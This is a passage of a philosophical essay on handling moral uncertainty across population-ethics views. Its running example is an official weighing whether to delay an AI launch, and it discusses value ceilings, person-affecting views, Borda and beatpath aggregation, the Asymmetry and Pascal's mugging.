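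Under expected value theory, a ceiling on value always leads to timidity, and Beckstead and Thomas show that the results can be strange. In one case, nobody here can affect whether a distant galaxy is full of good lives. One policy would create many lives here, but only if that galaxy is full. A rival policy would create a trillionth as many, and only in a circumstance a trillion times less likely, in which the galaxy is empty. Every timid theory implies that the first policy is not better in some case of this kind, because a full galaxy brings the universe too close to the ceiling for further lives to matter.

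A supporter of ceilings could accept this result because it makes sense to create good things where they are scarce. That answer is harder to give in another case. The citizens of a utopia have good evidence from historical records that their past was as happy as their present, but they can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible history. They can choose a modest benefit for everyone alive, which happens only if the records are accurate, or the same benefit for a few people, which happens only if the records are false. If the records are accurate, the world is already near its ceiling, so the benefit to everyone adds almost nothing. Under a ceiling, it can therefore be better to choose the benefit for the few, even though the records are probably accurate.

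The same argument gives the official a reason to neglect living people. If the 30-trillion ceiling applies to the value of all lives, and the future is as large as in the running case, another year of life for someone alive today is worth about one 55,000th of what it would be worth in a very small population. It seems perverse that her neighbor's illness should matter less because humanity is likely to flourish after both of them are dead. She can avoid this result by capping only the value of future people, but then she has to explain why their lives lose value as their numbers grow while the lives of existing people don't.

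Theories without a ceiling on value also have serious problems. A reckless theory implies that some gambles are better than every result they could produce. One example is the St. Petersburg game, which pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Every possible payoff is finite, but the game's expected value is infinite. Beckstead and Thomas show that such problems follow from recklessness even without expected utility theory, given some weak further assumptions. Timidity is therefore not obviously worse, and an official could reasonably give some credence to both kinds of theory.

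### Happiness and misery under a ceiling

The discussion so far has covered only good lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that anyone who caps the value of the future must also decide how to count bad lives. One option is to cap the total good and the total bad separately. Another is to subtract the bad from the good and cap the result.

If the official totals the good and the bad separately, she probably won't want a cap on the bad. A billion additional years of torment seem just as bad however much torment there already is. But then a large future can easily be worse than extinction. Suppose a miserable year is as bad as a good year is good, and only the good is capped, at 30 trillion life-years. The running case's future is then worse than nothing if more than about 0.4 percent of its life-years are miserable. In a future of $10^{24}$ lives, fewer than one miserable life-year in a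 trillion would be enough. The total view with this kind of cap would still overwhelm the official's other view, but in favor of the higher extinction risk.

A lower limit on value would prevent this, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think any meaningful one is implausible. If a world were already close to that limit and had nothing good in it, a few small pleasures could justify a vast amount of extra suffering.

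Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the cap makes the view far more tolerant of misery, but also erratic. If half of the life-years in the running case's future were miserable, that future would be worth nothing. If 49 percent were miserable, the good would outweigh the bad by 140 trillion life-years, and the future would have more than four fifths of the greatest value possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that such a small shift can turn a future no better than extinction into one that is nearly the best possible. They conclude that this view, with a low cap on the difference humanity makes, is the most tolerant of the bounded views, but they don't find it very plausible.

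### Uncertainty about the ceiling

Even if a bounded view is more likely than an unbounded one, the official can't be certain of it. Baker argues that this uncertainty is enough for astronomical future value to dominate the decision again, because a ceiling helps only if every view the official gives any credence has one. He cites Bradley Monton's point that one can always imagine more orphans who would benefit from a decision, and that each added orphan's well-being matters just as much as that of the orphans already counted. Baker agrees with Monton, but his argument requires only that an official who takes moral uncertainty seriously can't rule Monton's position out.

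Suppose she splits her 10 percent credence in the total view, giving 9 percent to a version that caps the value of future lives at 30 trillion life-years and 1 percent to the ordinary, uncapped version. The capped version contributes about 13.5 billion life-years in favor of delay, and the uncapped one contributes 350 billion. Existing people lose only 21 billion from delay, so the uncapped version is enough on its own to favor it. Launching would be better only if her credence in the uncapped version were below about 0.02 percent, or below one in 57 trillion if there could be $10^{24}$ future lives.

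One reply is that the two versions need not use the same unit of value. The official could use extinction as the anchor here too, and scale the uncapped view down until the future in the running case is worth 30 trillion units more than extinction, as it is on the capped view. Each life-year would then be worth about 0.4 percent as much as before. Human survival would matter no more on the uncapped view than on the capped one, and she should launch.

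Moorhouse and MacAskill have a good objection to setting the scale by the best possible future. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the part of the universe humanity could affect was more than a billion times larger than anyone had thought. Someone who used that scale would have had to cut the weight they gave an unbounded view more than a billionfold, even in choices whose effects had not changed. That would be a strange response to learning that more people could live, because it means caring less about each of them.

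Beckstead and Thomas give a more general reason to doubt the reply, since their argument never compares the views' units. They assume that each view ranks simple gambles by expected utility and that the official's own preferences do so too. They also assume that she never prefers an option that is no better on any view and worse on at least one. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her utility function is a weighted sum of the views' utility functions:

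$$u = \alpha_1 u_1 + \alpha_2 u_2 + \dots + \alpha_n u_n$$

Because all the weights $\alpha_i$ are positive, the sum has no upper limit if any one of the functions has none. If she denies that the views share a unit, she can choose the weights freely, but setting one to zero drops that view altogether.

Despite the theorem, she can still launch if the future is finite and she gives the uncapped view a small enough weight. But that weight may have to be very small. Suppose an existing life-year is worth 1 in her combined function, and a future one adds only a millionth through the uncapped view. Even if she ignores the capped version, delay becomes better once there could be about $6 \times 10^{16}$ future lives, and Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate is $10^{18}$. To keep the uncapped view from determining her choice as her estimate grows, she has to lower its weight each time, as the normalization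 rules do, but then her preferences no longer come from one fixed utility function.

Moorhouse and MacAskill test several ways of setting the weights on three views with equal credence. The first puts no bounds on value, the second only an upper bound, and the third both an upper and a lower bound. A good society confined to the solar system has 0.0001 of the value of the best feasible future on the unbounded view and 0.8 on the other two. If the gap in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three views, the average is about 0.53, which comes mostly from the bounded views.

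They then compare a cautious option with an ambitious one. The cautious option has a 90 percent chance of the modest society, a 5 percent chance of a near-best future and a 5 percent chance of extinction. The ambitious one has a 70 percent chance of a near-best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. With the shared gap between extinction and the best future, the cautious option comes out far ahead. Equalizing variance instead leaves it only slightly ahead.

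Comparing the views in pairs reverses the result. The unbounded view and the view with only an upper bound seem to assign the same badness to suffering, while the two bounded views seem to assign the same value to everything between extinction and the upper bound. If the official links the scales at those points, the stakes are highest on the unbounded view and the ambitious option comes out best. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that on the most plausible methods, variance and pairwise comparison, the unbounded view generally has more influence over choices among futures better than extinction. A possible counterargument they mention is that, before learning what the world is like, a supporter of the unbounded view would most want influence in worlds where far more value is possible than in this one, and might trade away influence here to get it.

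The outside ceiling seems safer from Baker's objection because it compresses every view, including those with no limit of their own. But the official can also doubt the rule that imposes it. In Baker's example, the fanatical view's preferred option scored 15 without the ceiling and 5 with it, while the other option scored 10 and 9.97. If the fanatical view's stakes grow tenfold, its preferred option scores 105 without the ceiling but still about 5 with it. An official who averaged the two rules, even with only 10 percent credence in the uncapped one, would then follow the fanatical view again.

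Baker notes that there is no accepted theory yet for weighing such rules against each other, so the official need not average them. She might instead hold that the correct decision rule applies to her whether or not she has good reason to believe in it. In that case, if the correct rule puts a ceiling on value, her doubts about the rule would not weaken the ceiling.

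## Person-affecting views that resist being scored

To maximize expected choiceworthiness, the official needs a number for every option from every view she takes seriously. Presentism provides one, the total life-years of people who already exist. Some other person-affecting views rank launch dates in a cycle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, or rank them without specifying how much better one is than another. Asymmetric views do provide numbers, but they count new lives mainly when those lives are miserable, and the numbers can be as large as the total view's.

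### Launch dates that beat one another

The launch date affects who is born, so some people might be born under two of the possible dates but not under a third. The table gives the well-being of three such people.

| Launch | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 3 | 2 | never born |
| June | never born | 3 | 2 |
| September | 2 | never born | 3 |

One person-affecting way to compare two dates is to look only at people who are born under both. Ben is the only person born under both March and June, and he does better in June, so June beats March. September beats June because Cleo does better in September. But March beats September because Ana does better in March, so every date loses to another. No scores can represent this, because September's would have to be higher than June's, June's than March's, and March's than September's. Presentism avoids the circle because none of the three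 people exists yet. Necessitarianism avoids it when all three dates are available, because nobody is born under all of them.

Some philosophers accept the circle. Larry Temkin argues in *Rethinking the Good* that the considerations relevant to comparing two outcomes can depend on which two are being compared. Ben's well-being matters in comparing March with June but not in comparing June with September, since he exists in only one of those outcomes. If Temkin is right, an outcome has no fixed amount of goodness, so there is no reason to expect the comparisons to produce a consistent ranking. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, holds that betterness can't be circular but accepts that duties to choose one option over another can be.

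Neither position determines which month the official should pick. If she follows the comparisons one at a time, she can move from March to June for Ben's sake, from June to September for Cleo's, and from September to a slightly worse version of the March launch for Ana's. She would then have a plan that is worse than the original for everyone it affects.

### Turning the circle into scores

Harm minimization gives each date a score that depends on the other options. The harm to a person is the gap between how well off she is and the best she could have had under any available option, with nonexistence counting as zero. The official adds up the harms to the people who exist under each date and picks the date with the smallest sum. In March, Ben has 2 and could have had 3, so the harm is 1. June and September also come to 1, so the three dates tie. If September is unavailable, March still scores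 1, but June scores 0 because Cleo no longer has a better alternative, so the official should choose June.

Thomas uses an example from Jacob Ross to show how bad the results of this dependence on the list can be. In the example, Adam exists whatever happens, and Eve might exist.

| | Adam | Eve | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 10 | never born | 10 |
| Option 2 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Option 3 | −200 | 100 | 220 |

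When the choice is between option 2 and just one of the others, harm minimization favors option 2. When all three are available, it favors option 1, because Eve could have had 100 under option 3, so her life at 20 under option 2 counts as a harm of 80. Adding option 3, which would be terrible for Adam, therefore makes both of them lose what was plainly the best choice.

The official could also score each month by adding up its margins over the other two, a method that Thomas attributes to Vong. Each month beats one of the others by 1 and loses to the other by 1, so they tie again. Under both methods, the tie means that the person-affecting view has no effect on the decision. All three months have a total well-being of 5, but if waiting until September also made extinction slightly less likely, the total view would favor September, and any credence above zero in that view would be enough to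 decide the choice.

The person-affecting view keeps some influence if the official combines the two views separately for each pair of dates. With a credence of 0.9 in the person-affecting view and 0.1 in the total view, Ana's interests count for 0.9 in favor of March over September. September wins if its lead over March on the total view is more than 9. It then beats both other months, which removes the circle.

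In a decision as large as the running case, the total view's lead is 35 trillion life-years, or 3.5 trillion after weighting. To preserve the circle, the people who would be born under either date would have to lose nearly 4 trillion life-years from the later one. If there were a billion of them, each would have to lose almost 4,000 years, but a successful launch gives each only 1,400. Swamping therefore returns once the circle is given numbers.

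Vong's sums also create stakes that the original view doesn't have. Suppose the official lists extinction, a good future, and a worse future containing the same people. On the person-affecting view, neither future is better than extinction, but the good one is better for its inhabitants than the worse one. Vong's sums count that margin in the good future's favor, so it ranks above extinction, and its lead grows with the number of people it contains. Anyone using these sums could therefore make survival look urgent by adding a worse future to the list.

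Thomas prefers beatpath, a method Markus Schulze devised for elections. Suppose the reason to choose June over March has strength 10, the reason to choose September over June has strength 5, and the reason to choose March over September has strength 1. The official can move from March to September, by way of June, using only reasons of strength 5 or more, but she can get back only by relying on the reason of strength 1. September therefore beats March, and it beats June by the same test. In effect, she ignores the weakest reason in the circle. If all three reasons are equally strong, any month is permissible.

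Beatpath handles duplicates better than Vong's sums do. If the official splits the June launch into a morning and an afternoon version, Vong's method makes September the only acceptable month, while beatpath still allows all three. Beatpath also eliminates the slightly worse version of March when all the plans are available at once. But it gives only an order, with September ahead of June and June ahead of March, and no distances between them that the official could multiply by her credence.

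### Ranks without distances

Other moral views only rank options, with no measure of how much better one is than another. MacAskill and colleagues suggest Kant's ethics as an example: murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger. A person-affecting view about what people owe one another could be similar. Someone might be sure that launching now respects living people's claims better than a short delay does, and that a short delay respects them better than a long one, but still find it meaningless to ask by how much.

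For such views, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule, another voting method. An option's score on a view is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The official multiplies the option's score on each view by her credence in that view and adds up the results.

| | Person-affecting view (0.9) | Total view (0.1) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | +2 | −2 | +1.6 |
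| Short delay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long delay | −2 | +2 | −1.6 |

The Borda scores don't depend on the stakes, and would be the same if the total view's lead for a long delay were one life-year or $10^{24}$ lives. Nor do they depend on the sizes of the gaps between options within each view. In the earlier three-option example, with 55 percent credence in the person-affecting view, the short delay won under variance normalization. Under the Borda rule, launching scores 0.2, the short delay 0 and the long delay −0.2, so the official launches.

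When two views rank the options in opposite orders, the short delay, as the middle option, can never win outright. If the two views have equal credence, all three options tie, although many people would see the short delay as the obvious compromise. MacAskill and colleagues reply that preferring it would be a form of risk aversion, which their default rule doesn't include.

A compromise can win when there are more views. In one example, a judge believes that a defendant is innocent but expects a deadly riot if she acquits him. She has 35 percent credence in a view that ranks conviction first, a retrial second and acquittal last. She has 34 percent in a view that ranks a retrial first and conviction last, and 31 percent in one that ranks acquittal first, a retrial second and conviction last. She would convict under My Favorite Theory but order a retrial under the Borda rule, since a retrial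 is at least second best on every view.

They reject beatpath and similar methods for combining views because raising one's credence in a view can make the outcome worse by that view's own ranking. In one of their cases, a military commander becomes more confident in a view that ranks option D above option B, and as a result the recommendation switches from D to B. This can't happen under the Borda rule. The objection doesn't apply to Thomas's use of beatpath, since he combines reasons within one view, but an official who used it across views would face the problem.

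### Near-copies and the size of an option

The simple version of the Borda rule is easy to manipulate. Suppose the official now thinks that a long delay exposes humanity to too many other dangers, so the total view ranks a short delay first, a long delay second and launching last. With 0.9 credence in the person-affecting view, launching scores 1.6 and the short delay 0.2. An adviser then splits the long delay into nine options that differ by an hour and that both views rank equally. This raises the score for launching to 8 and the score for the short delay to 8.2, so the official delays the launch only because the adviser split up an option that neither view ranks first.

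MacAskill and colleagues answer this with the same measure over options that they use for variance normalization. An option's score becomes the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it, and the launch again scores highest. The measure also lets the rule handle infinitely many options, which matters here because a launch could happen at any moment.

Someone still has to decide how large each option is. If the short delay covers one year of possible launch dates and the long delay covers ten, it seems natural to make the long delay ten times as large. But if launching now is the same size as the short delay, this makes the short delay win again, for the same reason the nine copies did. In *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, Nehring (2018) repairs the Borda rule differently, using weights that depend on how the voters rank the alternatives.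 He also wants to stop plainly inferior options from affecting the result, which a measure doesn't do.

Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, doubts that anyone can define a principled measure over all possible options without absurd practical results. His deeper objection is to how much the rule depends on irrelevant alternatives. Adding options ranked between launching now and a long delay increases the difference between those two options' scores. On a truly ordinal view, there is no underlying distance between options for the number of places to reflect, so the added options give no reason for the difference to grow.

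Ties cause a further problem. MacAskill and colleagues suggest equalizing the variance of the Borda scores when some views leave options tied, or when the official also has credence in views that specify how much better one option is than another. Tarsney imagines ten views which agree that only 100 of a million options are any good. Nine of them rank all the bad options, while the tenth treats those options as equally bad. The tenth view's scores therefore vary much less overall, so equalizing the variance magnifies its preferences among the good options.

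He says that the tenth view's favorite is then guaranteed to win even at 1 percent credence. This claim is too strong, because the other nine views can still outweigh the tenth if they agree. But the tenth view does have far more influence than 1 percent credence would suggest. One place in its ranking of the good options counts for about 58 places on another view, so at 1 percent credence its preferences among those options carry nearly 60 percent as much weight, place for place, as those of the other nine views together. A list of launch dates spanning several centuries would have a similar structure. A presentist would rank the dates that living people might see and be indifferent among all the later ones, while a totalist would rank every date.

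### Combining views in two stages

Tarsney tentatively prefers to combine views in stages. The official first maximizes expected choiceworthiness across the views that share a scale. She then treats the result as a single view with those views' combined credence, and uses a voting method to combine it with the views that only rank the options. This uses all the available numbers without inventing any.

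The procedure can give the total view more influence than the official might expect. Suppose she divides her 0.9 credence evenly between presentism, which shares the life-year scale with the total view, and a merely ordinal view that also favors launching. In the first stage, the total view's 35 trillion life-years outweigh presentism's 21 billion, so the group containing these two views favors delay. In the second stage, the group's weight of 0.55 for delay exceeds the ordinal view's 0.45 for launching, so she delays even though 90 percent of her credence is in views that favor launching.

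If she then gives up presentism and divides its credence proportionally between the other two views, the ordinal view has about 82 percent and she should now launch, even though the view she gave up favors launching. MacAskill and colleagues reject multi-stage procedures because of reversals like this one. Under their single-stage alternative, which equalizes the ordinal view's variance with that of the whole life-year group, she should launch in both cases. But Tarsney points out that their method can also produce such reversals when the decision-maker is uncertain about facts as well as ethics. MacAskill and colleagues agree that the problem needs an answer and tentatively suggest taking a single expectation over both kinds of uncertainty.

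The official could make every view comparable by keeping only its ranking of the options, even where the view also includes how much better one option is than another. Tarsney shows the problem with this using three decisions and three equally credible views. In each decision, one option is better by 1 on two of the views, and the other is better by 10 on the remaining view, which is a different view each time. Using rankings alone, the official sides with the two views every time and ends up with a total of 2 on each view. The opposite choices would have given a total of 10 on each view. As long as values add up across decisions within each view, she can see that her result is worse on every view without comparing units between views.

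### When only misery counts

Many people drawn to person-affecting ethics accept the Asymmetry, which says that we ought not to create people whose lives would be bad but aren't required to create people whose lives would be good. Harm minimization implies the Asymmetry. A miserable person would have been better off at zero, so her existence is a harm. A happy person who never exists doesn't add to the harm, because the official counts only people who exist under the option.

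This makes the stakes enormous for harm minimization in the running case. Suppose 1 percent of the future's life-years are miserable, and each is as bad as a good one is good. Raising the chance of that future by half a percentage point adds 350 billion miserable life-years in expectation, nearly 17 times what existing people lose from the delay, and harm minimization gives the happy life-years no weight. As with Rozendal's asymmetric views, the objection to delay grows with the size of the future, just as the total view's case for delay does.

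Thomas considers harm minimization far too hostile to new life. It forbids creating a group of three people if two would have lives at welfare level 10 and the third would have a life at −1. The view extends naturally to uncertainty as minimizing expected harm, but this forbids having a child who would almost certainly have a life at 100 if there is a minute chance that the life would be slightly bad. Any child has some such chance, so the view implies that nobody should have children.

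He argues from three principles that if either of these verdicts is right, so is the other. The first is that how to treat a choice depends only on what each person might gain or lose, and with what probability. The second is that, within any given state of the world, it doesn't matter which person is in which position. The third is that replacing each person with the same number of identical copies makes no difference. Together, the principles imply that a complete theory for choices affecting one possible person determines the theory for whole populations, and that a complete theory for choices without uncertainty determines the theory for choices under uncertainty.

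Suppose nobody knows which of the three people in the example will be the unlucky one. Each then has a two in three chance of a life at 10 and a one in three chance of a life at −1, which is a good prospect. If it is permissible to create one person with that prospect, it is permissible to create all three. Thomas therefore thinks that happy lives can offset miserable ones, even though they never create a duty to bring people into existence. A future that is good on average is then a reason neither for nor against survival, and the 350 billion miserable life-years no longer count against the delay.

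### Four versions of the Asymmetry

Thomas develops four theories of this kind. They differ on whether good new lives can also offset losses to people who exist anyway. On the soft versions they can, so it is permissible to let one person's welfare drop from 10 to 9 to create two more people at 9. On the hard versions this trade is impermissible. The theories also differ on the choice between having a child with welfare 1 and having a different child with welfare 10. On the wide versions one ought to have the better-off child, while on the narrow versions either choice is permissible.

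In the running case, the soft versions permit both delaying and launching, because the happy lives that delay makes more likely offset what existing people lose. On the hard versions, the official should launch, but only because of the 21 billion life-years at stake for existing people. The total view outweighs this reason for launching as easily as it outweighs presentism.

The hard versions have some intuitive support. In an example Thomas credits to Melinda Roberts, someone who can either feed a starving child or create an extra happy one ought to feed the starving child. But under his three principles, the hard verdict about the drop from 10 to 9 has an odd implication. We would have to give a single possible person a one in three chance of existing at 10 instead of a guaranteed life at 9. Thomas finds it more plausible that either choice is permissible, and he leaves open whether the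 hard or soft versions are right.

All four versions can still require sacrifices for the long-term future. Thomas imagines a future that will probably contain $10^{20}$ flourishing lives. There is a small chance of extinction instead, and an equal chance of a drab future with just as many people, whose lives are on average barely worth living. Someone can remove either danger, with the same loss to present people in each case. Thomas assumes that the drab future contains enough miserable lives that their expected badness outweighs this loss.

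| Version | Do nothing | Prevent extinction | Prevent the drab future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and soft | wrong | permissible | permissible |
| Narrow and hard | wrong | wrong | required |
| Wide and soft | wrong | permissible | permissible |
| Wide and hard | wrong | wrong | required |

Doing nothing is wrong on every version because the drab future contains so much misery, and preventing extinction is never required. The exception is a variant of the narrow, hard version in which the happy lives in each future offset only the miserable lives in that same future. On that variant, the drab future is no longer objectionable and doing nothing is required. Thomas tentatively rejects it because it would permit creating one person at 5 and another at −1 when one could have created only a single, different person at 5.

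This matters for the pace of AI because an extra year might affect how good the future is as well as whether there is one. Suppose the year's delay in the running case also removes a 0.1 percent chance of a drab future of the same size, in which 1 percent of life-years are miserable, and that the other possible futures contain no misery. The delay then prevents 70 billion miserable life-years in expectation, more than three times what existing people lose, and all four versions require the delay.

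Suppose instead that the delay creates that 0.1 percent chance. The soft versions permit either choice, because the happy lives that come with a higher chance of survival offset the misery. On the narrow, hard version, the official should launch, but still only because of existing people's 21 billion life-years.

The wide, hard version instead treats the future people expected under either option as if they were the same people and compares their average well-being. The small chance of a drab future lowers that average, so delay loses about 7 trillion life-years on this view. On the total view, delay still gains about 28 trillion. With 0.9 credence in the wide, hard version and 0.1 in the total view, the weighted loss from delay is 6.3 trillion and the weighted gain is 2.8 trillion, which favors launching. Delay would be better only if credence in the total view were above about 20 percent.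 A larger future would hardly change that threshold, because the stakes on both views grow together.

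## Whether domination by one view discredits the method

In the running case, an official who maximizes expected choiceworthiness should delay the launch, even though she thinks the view that favors launching is nine times as likely to be true. Some philosophers think results like this refute the rule. Others think the rule correctly accounts for how much may be at stake.

### Insurance or a mugging

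The usual example of stakes having too much influence on a decision is Pascal's mugging, which Greaves and Ord adapt from Bostrom. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use his secret powers to give you any finite reward you name. You are almost certain that he is lying, but if your credence in his powers is above zero, some reward is large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Hardly anyone thinks you should hand it over, which suggests that maximizing expected value gives the wrong answer when an enormous payoff has a tiny probability.

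The same theory works well for ordinary risks, such as explaining why it is sensible to insure a home even though the chance of ever making a claim is well under 1 percent. Greaves and Ord therefore want any repair to the theory to affect only the extreme cases, and they think the extinction scenario is closer to home insurance than to those cases.

Their main reason is that the total view is much more credible than the kind of view that clearly shouldn't dominate a decision. Someone who is more than 99.9999 percent sure that setting cats on fire for fun is extremely bad shouldn't let the remaining possibility, that it is extremely good, determine how she lives. The total view, by contrast, extends a plausible way of comparing outcomes that contain the same people, and a sizeable minority of specialists accept it. They therefore think an honest inquirer should have at least 1 percent credence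 in it and the critical-level views.

The running case looks like insurance by this measure. With 10 percent credence in the total view and a delay that cuts extinction risk by half a percentage point, the chance that the view is true and the delay prevents extinction is one in 2,000. At 1 percent credence, it is one in 20,000. Many people would buy insurance at such odds. The case also differs from Pascal's mugging because new evidence can lower an estimate of the future population as well as raise it, while a mugger can name a bigger reward whenever his victim hesitates.

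Greaves and Ord add that the total view's recommendations in their scenarios aren't repugnant and at most override rather mild preferences. This is less convincing for the pace of AI. A one-year delay takes an average of only 2.6 years from existing people, about 0.2 percent of what they could expect from launching now, but 62 million people die during that year, and each would have had a 90 percent chance of a very long life with an immediate launch. Someone who recoils from the delay may be reacting to those deaths. If so, she might reconsider how her person-affecting view counts them before blaming the method for combining views.

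### Lives barely worth choosing

Greaves and Ord concede that another result, which they call the Effective Weak Repugnant Conclusion, looks much more like the mugging. For any population, however large and well off, the official should rank some other population higher even though everyone in it has a life barely above her averaged critical level. The conclusion is "effective" because it concerns the ranking she should act on while uncertain, and "weak" because the averaged level may be higher than the point at which a life becomes worth living.

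Suppose 10 billion people are alive with a well-being of 100, and nobody will follow them. The official could instead create a world where they and everyone after them have a well-being of 1. With 0.9 credence in presentism and 0.1 in the total view, her averaged critical level is zero. If she uses a common unit, she should choose the second world once it contains about 9.9 trillion people in total. If her credence in the total view is only one in a million, she should still choose it once it contains about $10^{18}$.

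This is easier to believe than the original Repugnant Conclusion. On most rival views, the world of excellent lives is only moderately better, while on the total view the huge world's lead grows with its population. A person could therefore reject the total view and still see why she should hedge against it. Greaves and Ord expect many people to find the conclusion repugnant anyway, and since it holds at any credence above zero in the total view, they think it is a reason to reject the rule as a fully general one. They add that it justifies changing the rule only for extremely small probabilities of extremely large stakes.

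A repair limited to tiny probabilities wouldn't remove the whole problem, because the official reaches the repugnant result with 10 percent credence. If she refuses to reduce everyone alive to a well-being of 1 for the sake of 9.9 trillion such lives, she objects to how the rule treats an ordinary degree of doubt. Greaves and Ord allow for this reaction, but anyone who rejects the rule needs another way to handle moral uncertainty.

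### Borrowing a repair from decision theory

MacAskill and colleagues expect that whatever solves the problem of extreme stakes when we are uncertain about facts will also solve it when we are uncertain about ethics. Baker examines the proposed solutions and doubts that they work for ethical uncertainty.

One is Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which allows a cautious person to give less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. Such a person might, for example, square that probability. A coin toss that pays 10 or nothing is then worth a quarter of 10, or 2.5, instead of 5. Baker points out that large enough stakes still overcome the weighting if it leaves small probabilities above zero. In the running case, with launching set at zero on both views, squaring raises the break-even credence in the total view from 0.06 percent to about 2.5 percent. The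 official's credence is 10 percent, so the official still delays. If the future could hold $10^{24}$ lives, the break-even credence is about one in four million.

A weighting that reduces small probabilities to zero avoids this but has strange results elsewhere. It treats a lottery that pays one penny except for a tiny chance of doom as a guaranteed penny. Baker also cites arguments that such rules either ignore clear advantages of one option over another or leave a person open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together make her worse off.

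Caution doesn't reliably favor launching either. If the official assigns delay a value of zero instead, launching becomes the risky option, and its worst result is the loss to future people on the total view. The same squaring then almost doubles the case against launching, from 3.5 trillion life-years to 6.6 trillion. Baker notes that avoiding domination by enormous losses requires risk-seeking rather than risk aversion.

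Orthodox expected utility theory builds a person's attitude to risk into her utilities. Someone who maximizes expected utility may therefore take a certain \$49 over a coin toss for \$100, even though the toss has the higher expected payout. If utility also has a limit, no moral view can contribute more than a fixed amount to the decision. This limit is the outside ceiling from the discussion of caps, and the official may doubt that it is correct.

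The doubt wouldn't matter if, as suggested there, the correct decision theory applied to her whether or not she knew which theory was correct. Baker notes that one would also have to show that choice under moral uncertainty is a matter of practical rationality, that the same decision theory covers facts and ethics, and that the correct theory isn't open to swamping. The idea is also hard to combine with the rest of the project, because if ignorance of ethics is a reason to hedge, one has to explain why ignorance of decision theory isn't.

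Knowledge-first decision theory instead lets a person ignore any possibility she knows to be false, even if her credence in it is slightly above zero. You know that the mugger has no magical powers, so you can keep your wallet. But Baker argues that nobody knows that every high-stakes moral view is false. The official certainly doesn't know that a view is false if she thinks it has a one in ten chance of being true, so she still has to count it.

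Baker extends the argument to amplified theories, which are familiar theories with their stakes multiplied. An amplified theory gives the same explanations as the original and is just as simple, so little except raw intuition counts against it. He also argues from margins for error. Suppose a theory starts to dominate others when its stakes are multiplied by exactly $k$. A person who rejects that version as fanatical would probably also have rejected a version with a multiplier just below $k$, and she would have been wrong, because that version doesn't dominate. Her judgment is therefore too unreliable to count as knowledge.

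The argument from margins covers only theories near the borderline. It leaves open that a person might know a theory is false if its multiplier is a trillion times $k$, so Baker has to rely on the first argument for the extreme cases. The first argument somewhat helps defenders of expected choiceworthiness. As he says, wild factual claims like the mugger's usually explain the evidence much worse than their rivals do, and amplified theories don't have this defect. Following a high-stakes view is less like giving in to a mugger when the view is better supported.

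One could also accept domination by low-credence views. Baker expects that research into high-stakes theories would then become a top priority, and that the search for ever larger infinities would lead from philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism. An official who delays in the running case doesn't have to accept such domination. She can gamble on a view with 10 percent credence without agreeing to follow any view, however unlikely, on which enough value is at stake.

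### What the official would want

Makins wants to keep the rule's sensitivity to stakes without the swamping that comes with it. His proposal, mentioned earlier, keeps the credences but multiplies them by the official's own desires. She should maximize

$$ED(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} C(T_i) \times d(A \mid T_i)$$

where $d(A \mid T_i)$ is the strength of her desire for option $A$ on the supposition that $T_i$ is true.

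Makins argues that decision theory usually describes how a person should pursue her own ends. Expected choiceworthiness instead uses the values that moral theories assign, and these match her ends only if she cares about nothing except morality. Most people compromise between their moral commitments and their other concerns. That may deserve moral criticism, but Makins doesn't think it makes their choices irrational. A person can therefore suppose that a theory with astronomical stakes is true without wanting the option it favors astronomically more than the alternatives.

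In the running case, the official should delay if she wants the delay, supposing totalism is true, more than nine times as strongly as she wants to launch, supposing presentism is true. The ratio of the stakes in life-years is about 1,600, so her preference for delay can be much weaker than that ratio and she should still delay. If her credence in totalism were one in a million, she would have to want the delay about a million times as strongly as the launch, which few people would. Very unlikely views therefore mostly stop dominating the decision, and the result in the running case depends on what she cares about.

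People often compare desires under different suppositions, though the idea may seem obscure. Someone can want to go to the beach much more if it is sunny than if it rains. A harder objection is that, according to some philosophers, judging an act to be right necessarily gives a person an overriding motive to do it. If they are correct, an official who supposes that totalism is true will want whatever it requires, and totalism will again swamp the other views. Makins replies that anyone who believes this has little reason to object to swamping.

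The proposal changes the question, though. If the official is old and ill, she may want an early launch whichever moral view she supposes is true, and the proposal implies that it is rational for her to act on that wish. But she began by asking what to do about other people's lives when she doesn't know what ethics requires, and an answer that depends partly on how much she cares about ethics doesn't help her much.

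Makins's account fits public bodies even less well. It concerns individuals and takes desirability to be a real psychological quantity, which a ministry doesn't obviously have. If the ministry uses the official's own desires, the length of other people's lives depends on who holds that job. If it combines the desires of all citizens, it needs a way to compare how strongly different people want things, which is much like the problem of comparing moral views. A legislature could fix the weight of future lives by law, much as governments set a monetary value on preventing a death. Citizens could debate that figure openly, but it would be an exchange rate between moral views, and nobody would need to consult anyone's suppositional desires to apply it.

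### Following a single view

My Favorite Theory avoids swamping because it gives no weight to stakes. Gustafsson and Torpman (2014, *In defence of my favourite theory*) argue that it leads to consistent choices over time and needs no comparison of value between views. They also argue that its main rivals either need such comparisons or are open to moral versions of money pumps.

The rule's defenders also have an answer to the objection that it depends on how one counts theories. On Gustafsson's account, two versions count as one theory only if the decision-maker is certain that she will never face a choice on which they disagree. This test could still split the official's 0.9 credence in person-affecting ethics, since versions that discount later years of life at different rates would count as separate theories. With ten equally credible versions, the total view would be her favorite and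 she would delay. But the total view also has versions, for example about what well-being consists of, so the outcome could depend on which side's supporters have drawn more distinctions.

Gustafsson has a reply to a similar example. The critic might be assuming that people should do whatever is most likely to be right, but following that rule leaves them open to money pumps. Or the critic might think that the versions plainly belong together, in which case there is a natural way to group theories and My Favorite Theory can use it. For a pace decision, it seems natural to group views by whether they count people who don't exist yet. But a decision about inequality would call for a different grouping, and a rule for all of the official's choices needs the same grouping throughout.

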